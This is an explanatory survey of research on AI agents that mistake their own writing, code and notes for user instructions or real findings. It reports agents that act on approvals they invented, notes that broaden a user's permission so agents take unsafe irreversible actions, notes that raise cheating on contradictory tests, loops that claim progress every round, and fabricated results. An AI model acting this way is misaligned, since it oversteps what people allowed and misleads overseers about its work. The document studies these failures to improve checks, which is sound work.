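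Sometimes an agent writes a message and then treats it as an instruction from the user. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer who uses Claude Code, collected several cases in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). In one, Claude told itself that some typos were intentional, deployed the work, and insisted that Dwyer had said so. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval. A third user reported that Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented machine and then attributed it to the user.

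Other Claude Code users saw this while the agent was monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agent wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then followed its instructions, in some cases changing how it monitored the run. One user reported that the agent asked for permission to save some changes and then wrote an enthusiastic approval itself. When the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that, the agent replied that the message had appeared to come from them.

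Dwyer originally blamed the harness, suggesting that the software attached a user label to some of the model's internal text and the model then read the label correctly. Dwyer thought this would explain why Claude was so sure that the user had spoken. But confidence is poor evidence, since it had little to do with accuracy in the second word experiment. Dwyer later added that people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT, and that the mix-ups seemed to happen as conversations neared the context limit. A bug in one harness wouldn't explain all of that.

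The other explanation is that the model makes the mistake. Language models first learn to predict all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation, so a model can continue past the end of its own turn and write what the user might say next. If it then identifies the speaker by style, the invented message will seem to come from the user.

For the training-run cases, the second explanation looks more likely, because the model wrote the speaker's name itself. The harness may also have contributed, since it could have stopped the output at that point. Either explanation could fit Dwyer's own cases. The raw text that the harness sent to the model would show which is correct. If the message has a user label there, the harness mislabelled it, and if it sits inside the model's turn, the model misread it. Screenshots of the conversation usually don't show this raw text.

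### Recognising its own writing

A model that could recognise its own writing might catch some of these errors without any labels. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, calls this skill "amnesic authorship attribution". The model doesn't remember writing the text, so it has to infer authorship from patterns in it, much as an agent must with an old file after compaction.

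In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write short texts, then asked each model whether it had written each text. Only a tenth of the texts were its own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82% for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. Nearly all their guesses named a GPT or Claude model.

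Reluctance to claim authorship may explain some of this. GPT-5 justified one "no" by writing that it shouldn't do so without being certain. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) also describes several earlier, more encouraging experiments in which models recognised their own summaries or continuations, including one where a small Llama model succeeded on a range of tasks.

Newer models do better, at least when someone asks them directly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' side of a conversation. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 reasoning that argued against its usual preference on a trivial question, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. It spotted the insertions with 67.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, and never disowned its own reasoning. In another test, using replies from ordinary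 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned that a reply had been replaced.

Wang and colleagues also tested models on transcripts of coding agents, which are closer to the lake example. Some of the apparent recognition came from clues that had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the agent had succeeded at the task. An agent with this tendency would have trouble recognising an abandoned workaround as its own. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the evaluation software had added to another model's messages, and attribution rates changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all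 the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

Better evidence of recognition comes from inside the models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how five models processed their own and one another's responses. Each model predicted the next word with more confidence when the text was its own. For Llama 3.1 70B, this held even without a role label on the text, and adding the model's own label increased the confidence further. The effect was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters and grew with size.

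But models don't appear to use this signal when they answer questions about authorship. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer. To decide, the model compared the answer with a plan it had formed while reading the question. When the stored plan was swapped for one from a different question, the model could say it hadn't written words that it had. When the researchers inserted words and swapped in a plan that matched them, the model said it had written them.

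*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) had reported something similar in Claude models. When an experimenter forced Claude Opus 4.1 to say a random word, the model usually called the word an accident. If the experimenter had also planted the idea of the word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason.

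These plans are stored with the text that prompted them, so when compaction discards that text, the agent can no longer check an old file against what it intended to write. The confidence signal may also weaken. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested how well a model's own text could be identified by how predictable it was to that model. For Llama models, this method didn't consistently beat chance without the original prompt.

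### A file with no role label

When the agent in the lake example opens lake_temps.csv, the harness labels the contents as tool output. The label is correct, because a tool did return them, but it shows only how the text arrived, not who wrote it. The agent would get the same label if the file held real measurements. The label therefore fails as a cue to who wrote the data, even if the harness and the model both work perfectly.

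As long as the agent can still see the command that created the file, the command's position in the context could show that the agent made it. After compaction, or in a later run, that command is gone and the agent has only style to go on. A column of temperatures has almost no style, and in this case a random-number generator produced most of the digits. Even a model that recognised its own writing perfectly would find nothing familiar in the file, though it might recognise the script if that was still in the folder.

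Even if an agent could recognize its own output, that wouldn't tell it whether the data is real. An agent that downloads real measurements and saves them as a table has also written a file, and its notes on them will be in its own style. Placeholder data from a different model would look unfamiliar but still be fake.

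## What happens when coding agents build on their own unchecked changes?

Nothing in lake_temps.csv shows who wrote it, but code usually comes with a better record. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, where software called git records the date and exact contents of every saved change, or commit, so researchers can tell which lines an agent added and when. They can also write tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, and run them after each change without showing the agent the result. And they can start each request in a fresh conversation, which removes the agent's memory of its earlier work but leaves the work in place.

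### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when coding agents build on their own unchecked changes, using 140 open-source Python projects. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, turns stretches of each project's history into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one and submits when it thinks it has finished. Hidden tests then check the new request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request arrives in a new conversation whether or not the tests pass.

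The ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test, even if the agent broke something at request 5 and repaired it later. Only 39% of chains had no failures along the way.

Compounding explains much of this gap. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found that the risk of a first failure stayed fairly level along the chain, at about 3–6% per request, and that compounding this risk gives a figure close to the 39%. So these figures don't show that earlier mistakes make later work harder. Some failures also came from the tests rather than the agents. A model that re-ran the doubtful cases attributed about a sixth of all failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request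 or conflicted with it.

### Checked and unchecked code

Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different code. When the existing code had passed all its tests, every model did about as well on its own code as on the developers', with a gap of less than 4 points. Success fell when earlier requests were still failing, as these four models show.

| Model | Developers' code, checked | Agent's code, checked | One earlier request failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
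|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

The last three columns overstate the effect, because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. To correct for this, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% of the requests when it started from that code and 28.5% after a mistake of its own. The figures were 5.6% and 25.0% for Kimi K3. For Claude Fable 5 they were 13.1% and 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

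The failures in this comparison came from runs in which one conversation continued through the whole chain. Restarting agents on the same broken code in a fresh conversation tested whether memory mattered. Fable 5 then failed the next request about 4 points more often, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 showed no clear change. Losing the earlier conversation made little difference, probably because the agents hadn't noticed the mistake when they made it, so the conversation contained no warning about it.

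BOBA-Bench measures how agents build on errors they haven't noticed. It doesn't measure how often they mistake their own code for someone else's, although agents do this in a few of its cases.

### Why the mistakes stay

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run barely lowered the chance of failing the hidden tests, from 8.6% overall to 8.3%. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote rather than what the request asked for. Most mistakes stayed in the code. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again later.

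Asking another model to review the code didn't help much either. Reviewers judged 53% of implementations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the ten reviewers accepted most of the wrong code, and the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. Each GPT model accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models', although nothing identified the author. This resembles the generous self-ratings that Khullar and colleagues found, but it could also have a simpler cause. A model that misreads a request while writing the code may misread it the same way while reviewing.

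Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, that agents have more trouble noticing errors than fixing them. They collected 212 real changes that had introduced a bug, which developers later fixed, and gave agents the original task. Eleven models solved 60.7% of the tasks on average, but only 14.8% without introducing the bug. When told about the bug, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. The test is demanding because the human developers had also missed these bugs at first.

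In BOBA-Bench, after each failed request except the last, the harness sent the agent a message saying only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could be due to chance. When the repair worked, the next request went about as well as it did on checked code. Naming the failing tests helped much more. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round with the names and 16.8% without them.

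The repairs also broke some working code, because the agent had to change code it no longer remembered writing. The share of chains in which working code broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta also sent some agents the message when their code was correct. These false alarms led agents to break something less than 2% of the time when they were still in the conversation where they wrote the code, and 3.5–11.4% of the time in a fresh conversation. The two sets of runs weren't closely matched, however.

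### An agent that denied its own earlier work

In 44% of the failed chains, the first failure included breaking something that had worked before. The agent had usually built that part itself, a median of three requests earlier. Cuadron and Gupta traced one such case in Cleo, a library for writing command-line programs.

In request 8, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function. One marks the function as a command, and the other two describe its arguments and options. Each of those two also had to register the function as a command when used alone. The agent implemented this correctly, and its code passed the tests.

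Request 9, made in a new conversation, was for the three labels to work together on one function, with the command label completing the registration. It didn't mention what should happen when a label is used alone. The agent noticed this gap and looked in the git history for "any prior compatibility expectations". It found that the labels had been added in the latest commit, which was its own work on request 8, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve."

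The agent then rewrote the argument and option labels so that they no longer registered a command. The 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, and it submitted the change. The hidden test for request 9 also passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

The history correctly showed when the code had appeared, but the agent lacked the request behind it. It took the code's recent date to mean that nobody was relying on it, and so drew a false conclusion about the project from its own trace. Forgetting may not fully explain the mistake, though. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempt, while five got request 9 right, so its wording may have misled some of the models.

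### Starting with inherited failures

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code produced by their own earlier changes. The study made 1,996 such comparisons across five coding systems, each running on two models.

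Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code. When everything from the earlier tasks also had to work, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Nearly all of that loss came from cases where the agent's code was already failing earlier tests at the start.

| Agent's own code at the start | Comparisons | Success from developers' code | Success from own code |
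|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The first row is partly a matter of definition, because an agent starting from failing code has to repair the old fault as well as finish the new task. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in these cases. In the second row, as in BOBA-Bench, agents could build on their own code without any measurable penalty if it passed the tests.

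In 68% of the later tasks, the agent began with failures left over from its own earlier tasks. The tested agents solved only 14–53% of the first tasks, depending on the system and model, so this share would be lower for stronger agents. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, no trace was involved. The agent had made no valid change in the previous task, so the tests failed because a feature was missing.

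One case comes closer to self-contamination. An agent had to add a function that accepts text to a library for reading code changes. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent had to make another part of the library accept text. It solved this task when it started from the developers' code. But agents have good reason to follow a project's conventions, and when this one started from its own code, it read the faulty line-splitting and copied it into the new part.

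### Was the failure already there?

An agent that sees a failing test after an edit has to work out whether the edit caused it. It may decide that the failure was "pre-existing", meaning that it was there before the agent touched anything. There is a simple way to check:

1. Run the tests with the edit in place and note which ones fail.
2. Remove the edit. The command git stash sets uncommitted changes aside.
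3. Run the same tests again.
4. Restore the edit and compare the two results.

If a test fails only with the edit in place, the edit is probably responsible. If it also fails without the edit, the edit didn't cause the failure. A few tests give different results from one run to the next, so it's worth rerunning a test when the result is surprising.

In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 checked whether its latest edit had caused two test failures, but missed that its own earlier change was responsible. At request 2, it had written a function that prints a named block of data without a colon after the name, as the request specified. The visible tests still expected the colon because the developers' updated versions were among the hidden tests. At request 4, in a new conversation, the agent added an unrelated function and saw two of the old tests fail. It set that edit aside and reran the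 tests, and when they still failed, it described them as "pre-existing failures".

That was true of the edit the agent had just made. But the failures came from its own correct work at request 2. The agent put the colon back to make all the visible tests pass, which broke two hidden tests from requests 2 and 3. Those two tests passed again after request 7.

The check can rule out only the change that the agent removes. To show that the agent didn't cause the failure, the comparison has to use the code from before the agent's first session. Even then, git stash normally leaves newly created files in place, and it doesn't affect databases, installed packages or running services. If the agent has created a faulty settings file, the test fails both times and the agent wrongly concludes that it didn't cause the failure. Running the comparison in a separate copy of the original environment avoids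 this. In the colon case, the agent also needed to see request 2, because it couldn't tell from the code alone that the missing colon was deliberate.

Cuadron and Gupta chose the Cleo and colon cases for clarity, so these cases don't show how often agents wrongly call a failure pre-existing. In at least 43 of 300 sampled failed submissions, a test that failed in grading had also failed the last time it appeared in the agent's own test results. These agents had seen the problem and submitted anyway. Some may have dismissed it as pre-existing, but the count doesn't separate their reasons.

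Agents can also learn to predict the effect of an edit before they make it. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a one-sentence summary of what works and what is broken before every action, forecast whether the next check will pass, and state whether they trust the forecast. The training software then compared the forecast with the result. During this training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%.

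If an agent confidently expects a test to pass and it fails, the agent has reason to suspect its own edit, though it would still need to run the test without the edit to be sure. The summary is a weaker safeguard. Ge and colleagues leave it out of this stage of training because nothing checks whether it's true, so an agent that wrongly described a new failure as an old one would get no direct correction.

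### When the user edits the code

An agent can't assume that recent code it doesn't remember writing is its own, because users often edit the same files. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions in a collection of real coding work.

Researchers interrupted nine models during 200 repair tasks. When the agent reached the relevant code, the test harness inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task, along with a message from a simulated user who believed the edit was right. This could happen up to three times per task. The average success rate fell by 7.7 points, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder.

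The interruption itself did little harm. When the edits were small steps towards the right solution, the average for seven models changed by only 0.1 points. The message alone also did little harm, but an unannounced conflicting edit lowered the success of all four models tested that way, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Announcing the edit didn't reliably help. These comparisons of messages and edits used one run per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

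Tan and colleagues then examined 526 failed runs on tasks the same model normally solved. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The share was above 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and both MiniMax models, but 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often removed the edit and then wrote a wrong replacement. These labels cover only what the agent did with the edit, so an agent that kept an unannounced edit may have mistaken it for its own work, assumed it was part of the original code, or not noticed it.

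Shared editing also makes it harder to check whether a failure is pre-existing. Git stash sets aside uncommitted changes to existing files no matter who made them, so if a failure then disappears, either the user's edit or the agent's could have caused it. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used this command or a similar one to undo the user's edits. That was the right choice in this experiment because the edits conflicted with the task, but the same approach would delete a user's correct fix.

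## What happens when an agent treats its own notes as evidence?

A test can show that code is wrong no matter who wrote it, but an agent's notes rarely come with a test. Many agents keep short records from one session to the next. To answer a question, the agent searches these records, answers from what it finds, and saves the answer as a new record. The next search can return that answer along with the records it came from.

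Suppose the agent in the lake example saves a note that the lake is warming by 0.3 °C per decade. In a later session about fish, it finds the note and saves another that warming of 0.3 °C per decade is shrinking the cold water trout need. In a third session, it finds two notes with the same rate, but both trace back to the same placeholder file.

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the sources are independent and all say yes, the odds that yes is right are 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. An agent with no record of the copying sees the same three answers in both cases.

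### A toy model

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from any study. An agent starts with a store of four records that answer the same question, and one of them is wrong. At each step, the agent picks a record at random and saves its answer as a new record. It copies every answer accurately and deletes nothing.

Across many such stores, the average share of wrong records stays at 25%, because a copy is wrong as often as the records it comes from. But the share comes to differ widely between stores. The chance that a large store ends up with more than a share x of wrong records is close to (1 − x)³, where 3 is the number of correct records at the start. So about one store in eight ends up mostly wrong, and about 27% end up less than a tenth wrong.

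The first few copies have the most influence. The chance that the store ends up mostly wrong rises to 31% if the agent copies the wrong record first and falls to 6% if it copies a correct one first.

Suppose that at each step the agent adds a true record from outside with probability g, and otherwise copies as before. When the store grows from n to n + 1 records, this multiplies the average share of wrong records by 1 − g/(n + 1). When the store reaches 400 records, the average has fallen to about 16% with g = 0.1 and about 2.6% with g = 0.5.

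Outside evidence also helps more when it comes early. If the agent adds ten true records before it copies anything, an average of 7% of the store's records are wrong, and only about one store in 10,000 ends up mostly wrong. If it adds the same ten after the store has reached 390 records, the average is 24%, and about one store in nine ends up mostly wrong.

### The same loop with language models

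In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like this with real models. Each store began with ten records about the revenue of an invented company, and the false records had one digit changed. At each step the model saw eight records chosen at random and answered a plain question about the revenue. The software then added the answer to the store, which held 160 records after 150 steps.

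Five open-weight models each treated their own notes as evidence in 44 runs, starting every run with nine false records and one true one. In 173 of the 220 runs, more than half of the records in the final store were false. In 39 runs, less than a third were. Only eight runs ended in between.

The models did better than the toy model here, since blind copying would have left more than 99% of these stores mostly false. But Gemma 3 27B did much worse than the toy model when it started with one false record and nine true ones. Half of its 20 stores ended up mostly false, compared with about one in 500 under the toy model.

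The difference comes from how often a model repeats the false figure, given how many of the eight records contain it. In the toy model, the chance of repeating it equals the share of records that contain it.

| False records among the eight | Toy model | Gemma 3 27B | Granite 4.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 3% | 27% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 4% | 40% | 68% |
| 6 | 75% | 10% | 59% | 88% |
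| 7 | 88% | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma gave the true figure 97% of the time when the records were evenly split. It's unclear how, since the company was invented and nothing in the prompt showed which figure was true. These percentages come from stores where nine-tenths of the records were false at the start, which can reach an even split only after a series of true answers. So Gemma may have been following the newest records, which would also explain why it did so badly when most records were true at the start. Chen and colleagues did find that successive answers in a run were related in a way they couldn't explain.

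Early steps mattered a great deal, as in the toy model. In two Gemma runs, the model first saw seven false records and one true one. In one run it answered with the true figure and went on to write 148 true records out of 150. In the other it repeated the false figure and never wrote a true record. The runs used different companies, so chance may not be the only reason they diverged.

Models were harder to mislead about facts they might already know. With questions about real capital cities and nine out of ten records false, two of the models ended up with mostly false stores in 61 of 360 runs. With invented companies, the same two models did so in 67 of 88. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Chen and colleagues expected fewer than half of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o to end with mostly false stores, but all 20 of Claude's runs and 14 of GPT-4o's did. Both models are now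 well behind the best available.

The outcome also depends on how an agent searches its store. Real agents usually look for the records most similar to the question. In this setup, that search kept returning the same eight records, and stores then tended to stay as they had started. Searching by similarity lowered the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3% when the store started with one false record, and raised it from 93% to 100% when the store started with nine.

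### Evidence from outside the store

Chen and colleagues also replaced 15 of the 150 answers with true records. When these came first, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. The exact percentages are unreliable because each group had only 15 runs, and the setup with no true records gave 79% in the larger experiment, not 47%.

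The order stayed the same with more data. In groups of 220 runs with 45 true records each, the final store reached on average 59% of the highest possible false share when the true records came first, 67% when they were spread out, and 77% when they came last. The toy model gives the same order, and in both cases the reason is that one record makes up a larger part of a small store. This suggests that an agent should check a claim against its original source before building on it, since a check at the end must outweigh many more copies.

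### Checking a note before saving it

A harness could instead test each note before storing it. The simplest test accepts an answer only if most of the retrieved records agree with it. Chen and colleagues found that this helped when stores began mostly true. When stores began mostly false, the test admitted the false figure and blocked corrections. Three models' stores averaged between 73% and 93% false without the test, and all three ended at about 99% false with it.

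*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a better test, which compares a note with the text it is supposed to come from. A model rates how well the text supports the note five times, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software saves the note only if the average is at least 0.7.

They tried this on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a detail changed. Half of the notes were wrong by design, so the 50% starting rate below isn't an estimate of how often agents write false notes. The results are for Qwen2.5-32B.

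| Source of the notes | Wrong notes in the store, without the test | With the test | Correct notes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 50% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Long real conversations | 50% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Shorter real conversations | 50% | 36.7% | 7% |

The test works well when the support is in one short passage. In the long conversations, evidence for a fact was often implicit or scattered over many turns, so the model rejected many true notes. The real conversations supplied only 50 and 41 pairs.

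A consistent note can still be wrong, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. In the tests on real conversations, the model searched the agent's memory for support, and the researchers had already put the correct facts there. If an agent's memory held several copies of an error, the same check could favour the error, as the majority test did. Checking against the original source avoids this only if the source is sound, which lake_temps.csv is not.

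### Marking which records the agent wrote

Chen and colleagues tried labelling self-written records as a remedy, with mixed results. When most of the stored records were false at the start, labels showing where each record came from reduced the number of bad outcomes in only two of the five models. One model's chance of repeating the false figure fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Labels helped reliably only when they correlated with whether the records were true. They didn't in this loop, because an agent's answer is about as likely to be right as the records it read.

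In the toy model, such labels could still help if the agent used them to copy only from the four original records. Each new answer would still have a 25% chance of being wrong, so the average error rate wouldn't improve. But almost no store would end up mostly wrong, because a copied error would no longer make further copies of it more likely. An agent that counted only the originals would also find three correct records and one wrong one, no matter how many copies there were. Software could apply that rule automatically if the log showed which records were copies, whereas the models in the experiment had to work out for themselves what to do with the labels.

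### Notes that become rules

A note can also mislead even if everything in it was true when it was written. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

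A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than what the user had said. One stated that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It left out the limits of the original permission, much as compaction often drops the rules a user has set. In a later session, the agent cannot tell from the note alone that it wrote the general rule itself and that the user had been talking about one chore.

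The researchers then gave agents these notes in 300 simulated high-stakes situations, such as changing where a large payment goes. An action counted as unsafe if it was irreversible and the agent took it without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks.

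Badly written notes only partly explain the unsafe actions. When agents received the full transcript of the earlier chore instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10–60% of cases. The transcript showed exactly what the user had said and when, so these agents applied the permission too widely when they read it.

Notes about tests had a similar effect. Agents repaired outdated tests for correct code, and some noted, as a general procedure, to update the test whenever it disagreed with the code. They then worked on a benchmark where the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% without notes to 74% with them, though Claude Fable 5's barely changed.

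Liang and colleagues chose later tasks where the old permission or procedure didn't apply, and the software always loaded the note. Their rates therefore show how strongly a note can influence an agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### After someone corrects the source

Correcting an original record doesn't correct the copies. If someone fixes the wrong record in the toy model once the store has grown to 400, an average of 99 wrong copies remain.

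*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared two ways of handling changes to hospital records when a model had to list a patient's medications. Some systems reread the current records for every answer. Others answered from stored notes and updated those notes when a record changed. The software fixed the method in advance, so the study doesn't show whether agents would choose to reread a source after a correction.

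When a hospital withdrew a record, neither approach listed the withdrawn drug in any of 288 answers. This was expected, because the software had removed the record and every note made from it. It could do so only because it had tracked which notes came from which record.

In another test, a new version of a record changed the strength of one drug. Both models gave the new strength for all 13 patients when they reread the records, but for eight or nine when they used notes that the software had rebuilt or repaired. In the remaining cases, the notes contained the new strength but the model left it out. Most of those entries had also been missing from its answers before the change, so the old value wasn't persisting. A larger follow-up found no significant advantage for rereading in any of its four main comparisons.

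For short records, updating only the affected notes also used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading, once Chu counted the tokens used to make the notes. For records of about 10,000 tokens, notes took fewer total tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models' note-taking was cut short. Rereading only the relevant records used the fewest tokens at every length. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and larger ones might omit fewer entries. But saving tokens alone is a weak reason to answer from old notes when the sources are short and still available.

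### Counting activity as progress

An agent working in a loop can also treat its own account of its work as evidence that the work succeeded. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase signups. A program simulated the visitors, whose behaviour depended on whether the page had a clear signup button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. The agent couldn't see the results.

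Each run had six rounds, and after each round an evaluator decided whether to keep the agent's change. There were three versions of the evaluator, with three runs for each. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past decisions. The third was an outside evaluator that checked the simulated signups and kept a change only if they had risen. The site started with about 33 signups.

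| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't raise signups | Real improvements rejected | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 77 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 38% | 87 |
| Outside evaluator | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The outside evaluator's zeros are true by definition, because it used the same count that determined whether a change was an improvement. The other rows are more informative. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its reports didn't distinguish good changes from bad. When those reports were the only evidence, signups reached an average peak of 95, then fell by about a fifth as later changes made the site worse.

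The stronger model had access to everything except the signups. In a second task, it could check all five requirements for success in the files, and it made no mistakes. The agent's own report still led to wrong acceptances half the time. So the stronger model seems to have failed the first task because it lacked information that more careful reading wouldn't have supplied. The outside evaluator didn't need to share the numbers with the agent. When it told the agent only whether it had accepted the change, the final average was 110.

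With three runs per version, the exact figures could easily change. They also depend on how Park and Choi designed the simulated visitors, who were put off by many additions a web designer might consider sensible.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service, where an agent loop ran for 61 rounds over six weeks. The loop judged each round by whether it produced a new way of analysing the problem. All 57 rounds it evaluated passed, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but the loop could count that observation as new analysis and accept the round.

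An outside evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. In one round of the experiment, the agent removed the step where visitors confirm their email address. The stronger model rejected this because it would only add unverified signups. The simulated count rose by seven, so the outside evaluator would have kept the change.

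## How often does it happen, and how could the rate be measured?

Nobody knows how often agents mistake their own traces for discoveries. No study up to late 2026 appears to have followed traces through all five steps and counted how many became false findings.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), a blog post about H. Tamba's paper of the same name, reports cases in which the system killed batch jobs partway through. The terminal had already shown lines suggesting success, and the compaction summary recorded them as confirmed results. In one case, the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. A later session running on a different Claude model inherited the false confirmation. Tamba collected four such instances from 48 hours of work but doesn't estimate a rate.

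### What researchers have measured at each step

**Leaving a trace.** Yang and colleagues found fabrication or misrepresentation in 34.2% of 231 runs on tasks that no one could complete honestly. Ordinary coding work leaves less serious traces, such as unnecessary code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 6,728 successful repairs by 18 models, removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unnecessary, slightly less than in the developers' own repairs. Leftover debugging code was rare in these repairs, accounting for only 154 of the 3,987 unnecessary blocks.

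Summarising or merging notes can lose a claim's origin or caveats. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that summarisers lost a claim's unverified status in 10–13% of cases, and models that compress memories lost it in 36–90%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging memories kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. Ordinary bugs can also erase a claim's origin. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes software that rebuilt merged notes from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any record of origin that wasn't on the list.

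The least studied step is the one where an agent encounters its own trace again. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, 162 of 210 runs reread one particular file after compaction, but people, not the agents, had written it. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents their own code back with every new request, so their experiment couldn't show how often agents return to their traces unprompted.

Agents can misread their own traces. The models that Ranjan and colleagues tested identified their own words no better than chance after a delay. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 53 unsupported numbers in agent-written papers, and 47 of them were in the agent's own files but belonged to something else.

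**Errors that escape checks.** Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of those 47 numbers as correct, although it saw the same evidence as the human annotators. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own changes, the agents found 35.5% of the unnecessary code. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), experimenters altered entries in an agent's memory. The agent often noticed changes made mid-run, but it never recovered from changes to facts it had recorded before a context reset, because the reset had discarded the evidence.

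### The steps as a product

The expected number of false discoveries per run is the number of lasting traces multiplied by four probabilities:

false discoveries per run = traces × P(origin lost) × P(met again) × P(misread) × P(escapes checks)

Each probability applies only to traces that have come through all the earlier steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Rate | Left per run |
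|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves a lasting trace | | 20 |
| Its origin drops out of the record | 30% | 6 |
| The agent meets it again | 20% | 1.2 |
| The agent takes it for something it found | 10% | 0.12 |
| The error escapes every check | 50% | 0.06 |

The result is about one false discovery in 17 runs. Halving any of the rates halves this result, so a harness that lost track of the origins of half as many traces would help as much as a reviewer who caught half of the errors that now escape review.

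Errors in the four estimates also multiply. If the true percentages were all half as large, there would be one false discovery in about 270 runs. If they were all twice as large, there would be nearly one per run.
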